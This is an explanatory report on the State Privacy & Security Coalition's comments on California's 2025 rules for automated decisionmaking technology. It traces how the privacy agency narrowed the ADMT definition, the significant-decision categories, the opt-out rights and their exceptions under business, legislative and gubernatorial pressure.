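# The State Privacy &amp; Security Coalition's comments on California's automated decision-making rules

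## The coalition, the California agency and what was filed

The State Privacy & Security Coalition (SPSC, or "the coalition") is an American business lobbying group that works on state laws about privacy, data security and artificial intelligence. In February 2025 it joined 18 other business groups in asking the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, or "the agency", which now also goes by CalPrivacy) to narrow a package of draft rules. The package dealt with decisions that businesses hand over to software, with written assessments of privacy risk, and with yearly cybersecurity audits. The agency proposed the package in November 2024 and cut it back in spring 2025, and its board adopted the result that July.

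### The law behind the rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) gives Californians rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them, including the rights to see it, demand its deletion and stop its sale. The state's Attorney General wrote the first rules under the act. In November 2020 voters passed Proposition 24, which amended the CCPA and created the agency to write and enforce the rules from then on.

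The amended act also specifies what some of those rules must cover. They must require businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security to carry out a cybersecurity audit every year and regularly submit a risk assessment to the agency. They must also let people find out how a business uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) and opt out of that use, including profiling, the automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person or predict their behavior. One commenter, in a letter published by the CPPA (2025), quoted the statute's requirement that businesses answer access requests with "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), prepared before the formal proposal, listed the ADMT mandate beside several others, including a general one to further the purposes of the act.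 The statute does not settle which systems count as ADMT, and much of the later argument was about how the agency did so.

California law requires an agency proposing such rules to publish the text with a statement of reasons and take written comments for at least 45 days. If the agency makes substantial changes, it must open a second comment period of at least 15 days. It must also answer the comments in writing, and the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, checks the finished rules before they take effect.

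### Who the coalition is

In *HB 711* (2026), its testimony on a Maryland privacy bill, the State Privacy and Security Coalition said its members were over 30 companies and seven trade associations in retail, telecommunications, technology, cars, health care and payment cards. In its *Comments Regarding Title 11(1)(20)* (2020) to California's Attorney General, it had counted 30 companies and eight trade associations, and its list of sectors had also included fraud prevention and tax preparation. Carmakers, payment networks and retailers use personal information in very different ways, but they share an interest in narrower duties and in similar rules from state to state.

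The coalition's main public representative is Andrew Kingman, a lobbyist who runs a firm called Mariner Strategies from Massachusetts. His entry in the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's lobbying register, *Mariner Strategies*, describes him as counsel to the coalition and an advocate on privacy and cybersecurity in all 50 states. Before Kingman, Jim Halpert was the coalition's general counsel. The year after the CCPA became law, Halpert told legislators in New York that no other state had copied its language and offered to help them find a different approach.

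The State Privacy and Security Coalition often offers to negotiate when it opposes a proposal. In its February 2020 Maryland testimony, *SB 957 (Oppose)*, the coalition said privacy law should be left to the federal government, but it accepted that states might not wait and said it was willing to talk. In the State of Wisconsin's lobbying register, it describes its business as giving expertise to policymakers who want to strengthen their privacy and security laws.

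*The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), a report by Color of Change, a racial justice advocacy group that opposes the coalition, says the coalition coordinated with Vermont's chamber of commerce, retailers, grocers and ski areas to oppose strong privacy bills there. Lawmakers described companies with no connection to the privacy debate suddenly opposing a bill. The report also cites a count of 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms in 31 states that were considering privacy laws. That figure combines the coalition with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the trade group TechNet, so it doesn't measure the coalition's own reach.

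The coalition had taken a public position on automated decisions in California before the agency proposed its rules. In 2023, it and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) opposed AB 331, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decision tools. In a letter that the SIIA published, they agreed that reducing bias in consequential decisions was critical. They argued that bias exists whether a person or a machine decides, and that lawmakers should proceed with precision because the technology was still developing and might reduce bias.

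### What the coalition filed with the agency

The coalition's longest known filing with the agency is 12 pages long and predates the ADMT rules. Kingman submitted it on 23 August 2022 to comment on the agency's first package of regulations, a general update of the CCPA rules. The CPPA's index for that round, *Public Commenters During 45-Day Public Comment Period*, lists it as comment W33. It is in the same volume as a letter from Pindrop (2022), a voice-authentication company for which Kingman also wrote to the agency that week.

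Comment W33 is almost entirely an argument about legal authority. The coalition began by stating that a California regulation is invalid if it is inconsistent or in conflict with the statute, is not reasonably necessary, or exceeds the authority the statute grants. It then compared the draft with the act's text, section by section.

Its main target was the opt-out preference signal, a message from a browser or similar tool telling websites not to sell the user's data. The draft required businesses to obey the signal. The coalition read the act as letting businesses choose between obeying the signal and posting opt-out links, and quoted the clause under which a business "may elect" one or the other. The agency had already rejected this reading in its statement of reasons, calling it a common misinterpretation.

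The coalition made the same kind of argument about the purposes businesses may use data for. The draft judged a use by what an "average consumer" would expect when providing the information. The coalition argued that the act also permits any disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection, and that the agency could not add a stricter test. It also objected to a rule that would have made businesses hand over more than 12 months of records by default, because it read the act as requiring this only if a consumer asked.

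The coalition included substitute wording with some of its objections, such as a sentence to replace two provisions on service providers, the companies that process data on another business's behalf. It also recommended judging whether purposes are compatible by the factors European regulators use, such as the link between the old purpose and the new one. These arguments predate the ADMT rules, so they show the coalition's method but are not evidence of its views on those rules.

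The agency began public work on those rules on 10 February 2023, when it invited preliminary comments on audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. It received 53 comments by the 27 March deadline and six more afterwards. The coalition does not appear on the agency's list of comments, *Preliminary Rulemaking Activities on Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, and Automated Decisionmaking*. Ten of the groups that signed the 2025 letter with it do, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The coalition therefore filed no comment under its own name, but there is a small chance that it co-signed one of the few joint filings whose signatories the agency shortened to "et al."

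The joint letter of 19 February 2025 is the only document from the formal rulemaking that certainly carries the coalition's signature. Its signatories wrote that many of them were also sending their own comments, but did not say which. No separate letter from the coalition has surfaced from that comment period or from the second one, which closed on 2 June 2025, and no remarks by it have surfaced from the agency's board meetings of 2023 and 2024. Such records may still exist. The agency's compiled comment files are very large, and its written answers do not help to identify commenters. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers the June 2025 comments, lists them by number and subject, without names.

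### The joint letter

Nineteen groups signed the comments. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce is listed first, and Kingman signed for the coalition as its counsel. The other signatories represented retailers, restaurants, food producers, banks, broadband companies, carmakers, advertisers, market researchers, video game publishers and a range of technology firms. The text does not show who drafted it. As a signatory, the coalition is responsible for the contents, but someone else may have chosen what to emphasize.

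The groups asked the agency to "significantly narrow the scope" of the draft, which they called an existential threat to California's business environment. They gave their reasons in under three pages. They doubted that the agency had authority over automated decision-making technology that is not high-risk, or could introduce concepts such as "behavioral advertising" that the act does not contain. They also thought the audit rules were too prescriptive and the official cost estimate was too low. Unlike the coalition's 2022 filing, the letter proposed no replacement wording for any provision.

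The signatories also complained about the process. They wrote that companies and trade associations had repeatedly raised concerns with the board over the past year, but that this input had "virtually no impact" on the text. Someone at the board's last meeting had maintained that changes would be easiest to make during the formal rulemaking. The groups doubted this because the drafts had changed so little up to that point.

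The groups were complaining about results, not a lack of access. After the written round of 2023, the board discussed draft regulations on 8 December of that year, and in May 2024 the agency held three public sessions around the state to present its drafts and hear reactions. In a letter sent after the December meeting, one of the nineteen groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), wrote that it greatly appreciated the board's efforts to consider feedback. Such thanks are routine in comment letters and do not prove that the feedback had any effect. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, disagreed with the groups about the results, telling LAist that the rules had become "weaker and weaker" with each version.

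### Lawmakers, the board and the governor

The agency published the November 2024 draft on 22 November and at first planned to take comments until mid-January. After the Los Angeles wildfires, it moved the deadline to 19 February 2025, the date on the joint letter. *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), a letter from fourteen members of the California Assembly and four state senators, has the same date. The legislators told the agency that it had no authority to regulate AI and asked it to redraft all of the rules to reduce their cost. They also objected to board member Drew Liebert's suggestion that the Legislature could not adequately legislate on AI, and pointed out that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed almost 20 AI bills in 2024.

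The California Chamber of Commerce drafted the letter, which was on the Legislature's letterhead. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, confirmed this to Bloomberg Law for *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025); the Chamber declined to say whether it had played a part. The eighteen members who signed the letter vote on the laws that govern the agency, so the board had reason to take notice. But the letter is weaker evidence of opinion outside the business lobby than its letterhead suggests, because the Chamber also heads the list of signatures on the joint letter. No known evidence connects the State Privacy & Security Coalition with the drafting.

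On 4 April 2025, the board narrowed key definitions and dropped requirements that would have restricted the use of personal data for targeted advertising and for training AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Agency staff also reduced what businesses would have to document about privacy risks. Board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, warned that the agency was "now on notice" of repeated lawsuits if it passed the rules. The board told staff to revise the text in response to the public comments, according to MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* (2025). On 16 April, EPIC (2025) joined labor and consumer groups in a letter urging the agency to continue with the rules, and noted that the board had already weakened the draft.

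Newsom wrote to the board a week later, on 23 April. In the letter, quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, he warned that the regulations could have significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs. He said the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The narrower definitions and the retreat on advertising and AI training were already under consideration by then, so his letter cannot have caused them. LAist described the governor as supporting an existing proposal to roll the rules back.

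Governor Newsom's office may still have influenced the cuts made before the April meeting. He wrote that it had been passing the same concerns to agency staff "over the last year", which includes the months before that meeting. Staff also kept cutting the draft afterward. On 2 May EPIC (2025) complained that the draft had become significantly weaker since the board last met, and blamed the technology industry, some lawmakers and the governor. The timing of these later cuts doesn't show whether they came from the governor's influence, the board's own instructions or both.

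### From the May draft to the final rules

The board unanimously approved the revised text, according to the agency's announcement, which the law firm Foley reproduced in *California Privacy Protection Agency Opens Formal Comment Period on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025). The agency published this draft on 9 May 2025 and took comments until 2 June.

The changes listed in the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) are extensive and affect nearly every part of the package. The agency's deletions included the definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "behavioral advertising", the two terms that the joint letter's signatories had singled out as having no basis in the act. The signatories had feared that the formal process would leave the scope of the rules unchanged, but the revision came less than three months later. After reviewing the June comments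 from the second comment period, the agency decided to make no further substantive changes.

The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. The Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the timeline on the CPPA's rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions, such as those on housing, credit or employment, have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties that apply to them.

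On the day of the vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) predicted significant harm to the state's economy and accused the board of seemingly ignoring some 400 pages of public comments, along with suggestions the governor and about two dozen legislators had made in the spring. That accusation is close to the agency's own account of what happened after the June comments, but it does not fit April and May, when the board removed much of what the business groups had objected to.

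## Which automated systems and decisions the rules cover

Under the final rules, a business has to give notice about a system, offer an opt-out from it and explain its logic on request only if the system meets the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) and the business uses it to make a significant decision about someone. The agency narrowed both conditions in the May 2025 draft and kept them narrow in the final rules.

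### The definition of ADMT

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the November 2024 draft, defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that applied computation to personal information to "execute a decision", replace human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitate" it. The phrase "substantially facilitate" accounted for most of the definition's breadth, because it covered any system whose output a person used as a key factor in deciding, even if a person made every decision. The agency's example was a score about a consumer that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision.

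The draft did not explain how to tell a key factor from a minor one. Business groups noticed this, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* also recommended clarifying "substantially facilitate" to give businesses more certainty and to focus the rules on the highest-risk uses.

The agency dropped the phrase instead of clarifying it. In the final rules, ADMT is technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. A business "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The CPPA said that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use "at this time", and that commenters had asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions. It said it might revisit the definition later. It also cut "execute a decision", but only because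 it thought "replace human decisionmaking" already covered that.

Both texts exclude a list of ordinary tools, including web hosting, spam filters, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, unless the business uses them to replace human decisionmaking. The November draft gave two spreadsheet examples. A business was using ADMT if it ran regression analyses on its best managers' personal information and then picked junior employees with similar characteristics for promotion. A manager who used a spreadsheet to add up scores that colleagues had given each employee was not using ADMT, because the spreadsheet only organized human judgments. The agency later deleted both examples as unnecessary.

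In the June 2025 comments, some commenters asked the CPPA to exclude the listed tools unconditionally. They argued that the rules should not cover a company that decides something solely with a calculator, even if doing so might be unwise. The CPPA refused because businesses could then use a listed tool to get around the rules. The definition of ADMT can therefore include a very simple tool and exclude a sophisticated one if a person is sufficiently involved.

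Profiling caused a separate dispute. The CCPA treats profiling as part of ADMT, and the May draft repeated this without qualification. Commenters feared this would cover harmless activity, such as personalizing the content a customer sees. One proposal was to cover only profiling that "replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The CPPA answered that no further clarification was necessary, but it added almost exactly those words and classed the addition as a non-substantial change.

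CCIA, which signed the joint letter, has claimed that the agency adopted suggestions from it and others. The profiling amendment and the agency's stated reason for narrowing the definition both support the view that comments changed the text, but it is unclear whose comments did so because several commenters often made the same request.

### The test of human involvement

The final definition depends on what counts as human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the test, which sets three requirements for the person reviewing the output:

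1. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer must review and analyze the output, along with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any one of these requirements, the business is deciding without human involvement and the system is ADMT. A manager fails the test if they understand a score but must follow it, or if they are free to overrule the score but look at nothing else.

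A group of twelve commenters in June called the test too vague. They objected most to the word "relevant", which they thought businesses would interpret inconsistently, and warned that nobody could review everything that might be relevant. They proposed "necessary" instead. They also wanted the CPPA to ask whether the reviewer was equipped to analyze outputs when appropriate, so that a person would not have to review every result. The CPPA kept its wording but said the reviewer does not have to review "all" information.

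Three other commenters thought the test was too weak. They cited automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as a description of the system's logic from its developer. The CPPA answered that reviewers must already devote the necessary time and resources because the test requires them to analyze the output. This reading helps consumers, but it appears in the agency's answers and not in the test. The test sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many decisions one person may handle.

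### A résumé-ranking tool under both texts

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants by their résumés, and a recruiter reads the ranking before rejecting anyone. Decisions about employment opportunities are significant decisions in both texts, so whether the rules cover this use depends only on whether the software is ADMT.

Under the November 2024 draft, software that ranked job applicants was automated decision-making technology (ADMT) if its ranking was a key factor in rejections, even if the recruiter also read the résumés carefully. If the recruiter treated the ranking as a minor consideration, the software was probably outside the definition.

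Under the final rules, whether the ranking software is ADMT depends on what the recruiter knows, does and is allowed to do. It is not ADMT if the recruiter understands what the ranking measures, reads the résumés and is free to advance someone near the bottom, even if the ranking influences the recruiter more than anything else. If the recruiter reads only the ranking and rejects everyone below fiftieth place, the software is ADMT, because the recruiter has ignored the résumés, which are plainly relevant. It is also ADMT if company policy requires the recruiter to follow the ranking, or if the recruiter does not know what the scores mean.

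If 1,000 people apply for a job, a recruiter may closely study the 50 that a tool ranks highest and never look at the other 950. Commenters asked the CPPA to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool by keyword. The agency declined, partly because it was unclear what the term would include. It added that the ADMT requirements would apply to a business that used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. By the same reasoning, the ranking tool would be ADMT for the 950 applicants it in effect rejected, but not for the 50 whose applications a person properly considered.

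### Which decisions are significant

The final rules, as quoted by the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), define a significant decision as one that results in the provision or denial of services or opportunities in five areas. The November 2024 draft covered eight areas. The table compares the two lists, using the changes the CPPA described in its final statement of reasons.

| Subject of the decision | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
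|---|---|---|
| Financial or lending services | Covered | Covered, with a new definition |
| Housing | Covered | Covered, except decisions based solely on vacancy and payment |
| Education enrollment or opportunities | Covered | Covered |
| Employment or contracting opportunities, or compensation | Covered | Covered, but the assignment of work counts only for employees |
| Healthcare services | Covered | Covered, with a new definition |
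| Insurance | Covered | Removed |
| Criminal justice | Covered | Removed |
| Essential goods and services | Covered | Removed |

The agency also removed the words "access to", which had extended the draft beyond decisions to provide or deny something. It stated that advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision. The CPPA explained nearly all of these cuts by saying they would simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". It did not argue that automated decisions about insurance or essential goods carry less risk than those about housing or credit.

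Under the revised rules, an employer that uses software to assign shifts to its employees is making significant decisions about them. Using software to allocate deliveries to independent contractors doesn't count as a significant decision, although decisions about their pay still do. One commenter in June asked the CPPA to exclude all day-to-day decisions about contract work. The CPPA refused to exclude independent contracting because the CCPA expressly protects independent contractors.

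The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, which was no longer needed because the rules had stopped using the term by May 2025. The definition had covered any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. Its examples included large language models and facial recognition.

The deletion did not exempt AI from the rules. One June commenter worried that companies would now describe their algorithms as AI and claim that the ADMT definition did not cover them. The CPPA replied that the requirements apply to any ADMT used for a significant decision, including ADMT that relies on AI. It gave a similar answer to a commenter who wanted lighter treatment for AI agents that automate routine business functions. Such an agent is covered only if a business uses it as ADMT to make a significant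 decision.

### The dispute over the agency's authority

The coalition's only known legal objection to these definitions is in the joint letter that CalChamber (2025) published. The signatories doubted that the agency could regulate ADMT that is not high-risk or does not affect privacy, or that it could define artificial intelligence. They said that AI appeared in neither the CCPA nor the section that authorizes the rules, which they cited as 1798.85, apparently a slip for 1798.185. The argument is two sentences long and does not analyze the statute's wording.

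CalChamber (2025) made a related argument in comments dated a day earlier, accusing the agency of exceeding its statutory authority and encroaching on the efforts of the Legislature and the governor to strike a balance on ADMT. The coalition did not sign those comments. The eighteen legislators who wrote to the agency that month took a similar position.

Two years earlier, the coalition had joined SIIA's *Letter of Opposition on AB 331*, which objected to rules on automated decisions on policy grounds. The letter warned that overregulation could undermine beneficial uses of automated decision tools, such as repetitive data entry, checking current work against past work, quick credit approvals and spotting unusual account activity that may indicate fraud. The two groups asked for "greater clarity, precision, and narrowing of the bill" but did not question the Legislature's power to pass it.

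The final California rules partly meet that earlier request by leaving out data entry and other uses that do not decide anything important about a person. But they still cover one of the letter's main examples. If a lender uses software to approve or deny credit and nobody reviews the result, the software is ADMT making a significant decision. The coalition's concern about precision is easier to address than its request to protect the benefit of quick automated approvals, because those approvals are often quick due to the lack of human review.

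The wording of the CCPA gives little support to the claim that the agency may regulate only high-risk ADMT. As the CPPA quoted it, the act calls for rules on access and opt-out rights "with respect to a business' use of automated decisionmaking technology ...", with no risk threshold. The same section requires cybersecurity audits and risk assessments only where processing presents a significant risk, so the drafters of Proposition 24 evidently knew how to write such a limit but did not write one for ADMT.

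The signatories' argument about technology that does not affect privacy was stronger, because the agency also relied on its general power to adopt rules that further the purposes of the CCPA, which is a privacy law. A rejected job applicant may have willingly handed over a résumé and may object to an unfair decision, not to any loss of privacy. But both definitions of ADMT cover only technology that processes personal information, and the act creates the access and opt-out rights. The agency probably could not carry out the act's instruction without regulating some decisions whose main harm is unfairness.

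One June commenter argued that even the narrower definition went too far because the agency could regulate only fully automated systems. The CPPA answered that its mandate is not limited to "solely" automated decisionmaking. That is a correct reading of the statute, but it does not prove that the November 2024 draft was lawful in every respect. The act does not define ADMT, and one could reasonably read "decisionmaking technology" as technology that makes decisions, not technology that informs them.

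The agency maintained that it had the authority to adopt either the original or the revised definition, and presented the narrowing as a choice. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) covers only the narrowed text, so it does not settle whether the agency could have kept the broader one.

The signatories' claim about artificial intelligence was out of date when they made it. According to the CPPA, an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2025, seven weeks before the joint letter, added AI systems capable of outputting personal information to the formats listed in the CCPA's definition of personal information. The letter referred to the act as amended by Proposition 24, which may explain the omission. The amendment did not instruct the agency to regulate AI in general, but the term was in the statute, and the agency could already regulate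 AI that processes personal information without defining AI.

### The criticism that light review is enough

EPIC and labor and civil society groups, by contrast, argued that the new definition was too narrow because a business could now take a system out of the rules by adding a small amount of human review. Seven June commenters made this argument in the CPPA's summary, which lists them by number but not by name. They said that even "glancing" human involvement would be enough, and that companies could in effect certify themselves as exempt.

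Supporters of broader rules cited Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated tools in employment decisions. They said businesses had avoided that law by keeping a person minimally involved. They added that research shows people rely too heavily on automated systems, so a person's presence does not guarantee independent judgment. They asked the agency to cover systems that assist human decisions as well as those that replace them, or at least systems whose outputs people rely on heavily. Some wanted to return to a broader definition from the summer of 2023.

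The New York example is relevant because it concerns hiring, where employers have an incentive to keep their tools outside the law. The agency's summary of the argument includes no figures on how many employers had done so. The critics also cited the CCPA's definition of profiling, which includes predictions about a person's performance at work, and argued that a rule limited to decisions without human involvement was narrower than the statute required.

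The CPPA rejected all of this. It described human involvement as a "clear performance-based standard" and said that a business cannot exempt itself by certification, because using ADMT, as the rules define it, without complying would violate the CCPA. It added that existing anti-discrimination laws still protect workers, as does the requirement that businesses assess the risks of certain automated processing in the workplace.

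The agency is right that a glance does not satisfy the test, which requires analysis of the output and other relevant information. The critics have a stronger argument about enforcement, because the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the standard. If it decides they do, it does not have to send an ADMT notice, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked the résumés. The agency can investigate, but it would first need a reason to suspect that the review was superficial.

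California lawmakers have since set a stricter standard for some decisions about employees. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions. A human reviewer must independently verify the result using information from outside the system. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its review requirement covers discipline and dismissal, so it would not help the applicants in the résumé example.

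### Colorado's different threshold

When the CPPA narrowed its rules in 2025, it justified the change partly as making them more consistent with laws elsewhere. It said the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the Colorado Privacy Act take a similar approach to significant decisions. Colorado has since passed SB 26-189, a law specifically on automated decisions. It replaces the broader Colorado AI Act of 2024, which never took effect.

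Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's ADMT duties both apply from 1 January 2027, but the two states have "vastly different thresholds", according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. One reason is that California's rules depend on the CCPA, which applies only to organizations that it defines as businesses. That definition excludes government bodies and many nonprofits. A nonprofit hospital in California could therefore let software reject job applicants without human review and owe them nothing under the ADMT rules. A company that operates in both states can't assume that a system outside California's rules is also outside Colorado's.

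## When people can opt out of automated decisions

The agency kept the sequence of notice, opt-out and explanation from its November 2024 draft. But it required an opt-out for only one use of ADMT, down from five, and loosened the conditions of two important exceptions.

### Notice, opt-out and access

A property company that uses software to accept or reject rental applicants, with no employee reviewing the results, must give each applicant a "Pre-use Notice". It must do so by the time it collects the information the software will process or, if it already holds that information for another purpose, before the software processes it. As some commenters had asked, the CPPA let businesses combine this notice with the one they already give when they collect personal information.

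The notice must name the specific decision. Some businesses wanted to write that they used ADMT "to improve our services", but the agency answered that this phrase would never be enough because it does not describe a decision. According to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the notice must also explain which categories of personal information affect the output, what type of output the system generates and how the business uses it. The property company must say how it will decide about applicants who opt out, for example by having an employee read their applications.

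An applicant does not have to verify their identity to opt out. The company may let applicants opt out of individual systems, but it must also offer a single option to opt out of all of them. It may refuse a request it believes is fraudulent if it explains why. Otherwise it must stop using the system on the applicant's information, and tell anyone to whom it disclosed the information through that system to do the same.

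The right of access applies even if an exception lets the company refuse the opt-out. Once the company has verified the applicant's identity, it must explain how it used the output to reach its decision, and describe the system's logic well enough for the applicant to understand how the software processed their information. The company may include the applicant's actual score but doesn't have to. One commenter in the second comment period said this made access a "hollow promise" for a worker who wants to know why software led to their dismissal. The CPPA replied that workers would still receive meaningful information about the logic and the outcome.

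None of these duties apply to information the CCPA exempts, including certain data covered by federal financial, credit-reporting and health privacy laws. Some automated lending decisions may therefore fall partly or wholly outside the rules.

Several business commenters wanted notice and access only after an unfavorable decision. The agency refused because the act requires meaningful information about the logic and likely outcome, and does not limit this to unfavorable decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that the agency had no authority to require pre-use notices at all. The act mentions only "access and opt-out rights", but people need to know about an opt-out to use it, which supports requiring a short notice more easily than a detailed one.

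### The five uses in the November 2024 draft

The draft gave people a right to opt out of ADMT when a business used it for any of the following:

- **Significant decisions**, such as whether to rent someone an apartment.
- **Profiling at work or school**, meaning automated evaluation of people such as employees, job applicants and students.
- **Profiling in public places** through systematic observation. The California Privacy Protection Agency defined these places broadly enough to include shops, restaurants, hospitals, streets and parks.
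- **Profiling for behavioral advertising**, including advertising based on what people do on a business's own website.
- **Training ADMT** with people's personal information.

The final rules keep the opt-out only for significant decisions. A shopping mall that tracks visitors with cameras to predict what they will buy does not have to offer an opt-out, and neither does a company that trains a hiring tool on its employees' records. Businesses must still assess the risks of some profiling and training, but this requirement does not give the people affected a way to refuse.

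Profiling can still trigger the opt-out if it leads to a significant decision without adequate human review. An employer has to comply if its software measures how fast employees work and then decides on its own whom to promote, but not if the employer only studies the measurements. The agency said it had narrowed the uses to simplify implementation and to come closer to the laws of other jurisdictions, but did not say that the uses it dropped were harmless.

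### When a business may refuse an opt-out

The agency kept three of the draft's exceptions to the opt-out and deleted those it considered unnecessary once it had narrowed the rest of the rules.

| Exception | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a human reviewer | Appeal to a "qualified" reviewer, who had to consider information from the consumer | Reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it with other relevant information, consider what the consumer submits and have authority to change the decision |
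| Admission, acceptance or hiring | ADMT necessary for this purpose and used solely for it; prior evaluation for accuracy and discrimination; policies, procedures and training | ADMT used solely for this purpose; it must work for the business's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate |
| Allocation of work and compensation | Same conditions as for hiring | Same conditions as for hiring |
| Profiling at work or school | Separate exception, with accuracy and nondiscrimination safeguards | Removed, along with the use itself |
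| Security, fraud prevention and safety | Intended only for profiling at work, at school or in public places | Removed |

The appeal exception matters most because a business can use it for any significant decision. The property company can refuse every opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a suitable human reviewer. Applicants can then ask a person to change the software's decision, but they cannot stop the software from making it. The agency explained that some businesses could not involve a person at the time of the decision but could provide an appeal later. It declined one commenter's request to guarantee the opt-out whether or not a business offered appeals.

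An employer-side commenter complained that offering an appeal was the same as offering a complete opt-out. Reviewing each case may well take similar work, but the appeal exception should leave most businesses with fewer cases to review, because anyone can opt out in advance, while usually only people who have been rejected have a reason to appeal.

A hurried appeal would do little good. In *Comments of Consumer Reports*, Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025) cited a ProPublica investigation which found that doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, using a system that let them reject claims without opening the patient's file. They used the case to criticize the new definition of ADMT, but the same pressure to work quickly could affect appeals. A review that short would not meet the conditions of the appeal exception, but the person appealing would have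 trouble finding out how long it took.

The hiring exception applies to the earlier example of an employer whose software ranks 1,000 résumés and whose recruiter never looks at 950 of them. The employer must give those applicants notice and answer their access requests, but it can refuse to let them opt out if it uses the tool only to assess whether to hire them and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The CPPA said an opt-out might not be feasible in hiring, for example for same-day jobs. One commenter wanted the exception to cover all employment decisions. The agency answered that a business was unlikely to fire so many people in one day that an opt-out would be unworkable.

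Oddly, this means that an employee dismissed by software must have either an opt-out or an appeal, while one whose shifts or pay are set by software may have neither if the system meets the conditions in the table.

Under the draft, a business had to evaluate its system and adopt safeguards before claiming the exception for hiring, work allocation and pay. The final rules require neither, but the system must actually work and must not unlawfully discriminate. This is stricter in one respect, because a business that tested its system carefully could still fail the standard. Business commenters saw this risk and asked for a duty to take "reasonable steps" instead, but the agency rejected the request.

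Another commenter argued that an employer could now just announce that its system did not discriminate. The agency correctly replied that the employer must actually comply, but an employer that never tests its system may not know whether it discriminates, and a rejected applicant is even less likely to know. Much will depend on enforcement. Agency staff told the board in fall 2025 that they had hundreds of ongoing investigations and enforcement actions, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). Those cases predate the ADMT duties, so they don't show how closely the agency will examine these exceptions.

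Businesses objected most to losing the exception for security, fraud prevention and safety. Eight numbered comments in the second comment period asked the agency to restore it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said removing it was contrary to businesses' ability to protect personal and confidential information. Businesses feared that people could opt out of the systems meant to catch them. But the final rules don't require an opt-out for a fraud check that makes no significant decision. If a fraud check rejects a rental applicant on its own, the property company can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. The agency also noted that a business may deny an opt-out request it believes is fraudulent.

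### The dispute over "behavioral advertising"

The coalition's recorded objection to the opt-out provisions, made in a joint letter that CalChamber published, is that the CCPA does not contain the concept of "Behavioral Advertising." The signatories did not discuss what the term would cover or how an advertising opt-out would work.

The act uses the term "cross-context behavioral advertising" for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses, websites or apps. The November 2024 draft used a broader term, "behavioral advertising", which also covered advertising based on activity within a business's own websites, apps or services.

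Suppose an online running-shoe shop uses a customer's purchases there to predict what else they might like, then shows them ads for its own socks. The draft rules treated this as behavioral advertising, though not the cross-context kind, and would have let the customer opt out of the profiling behind it. The final rules don't require the shop to offer an ADMT opt-out in this case. If the shop shares the purchase record with an advertising network so that the customer sees ads on a news site, the customer can use the act's existing right to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal information.

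The draft generally excluded ads based only on what a customer was doing during that visit, such as an ad for socks shown to someone looking at shoes, as long as the shop did not build a profile from the visit or disclose the information to a third party.

The signatories were right that the act does not define behavioral advertising as a separate term. That does not settle the question, because an agency carrying out a statute often has to define terms that the statute does not. A better argument would be that the act's drafters chose to regulate only cross-context advertising, and that the agency could not go further. CCIA, another signatory, argued something close to this in its own comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency. It asked the agency to keep the cross-context limit and warned that the new definition could cover almost any data used in personalized ads. It also argued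 that an ad does not itself make a decision about a consumer.

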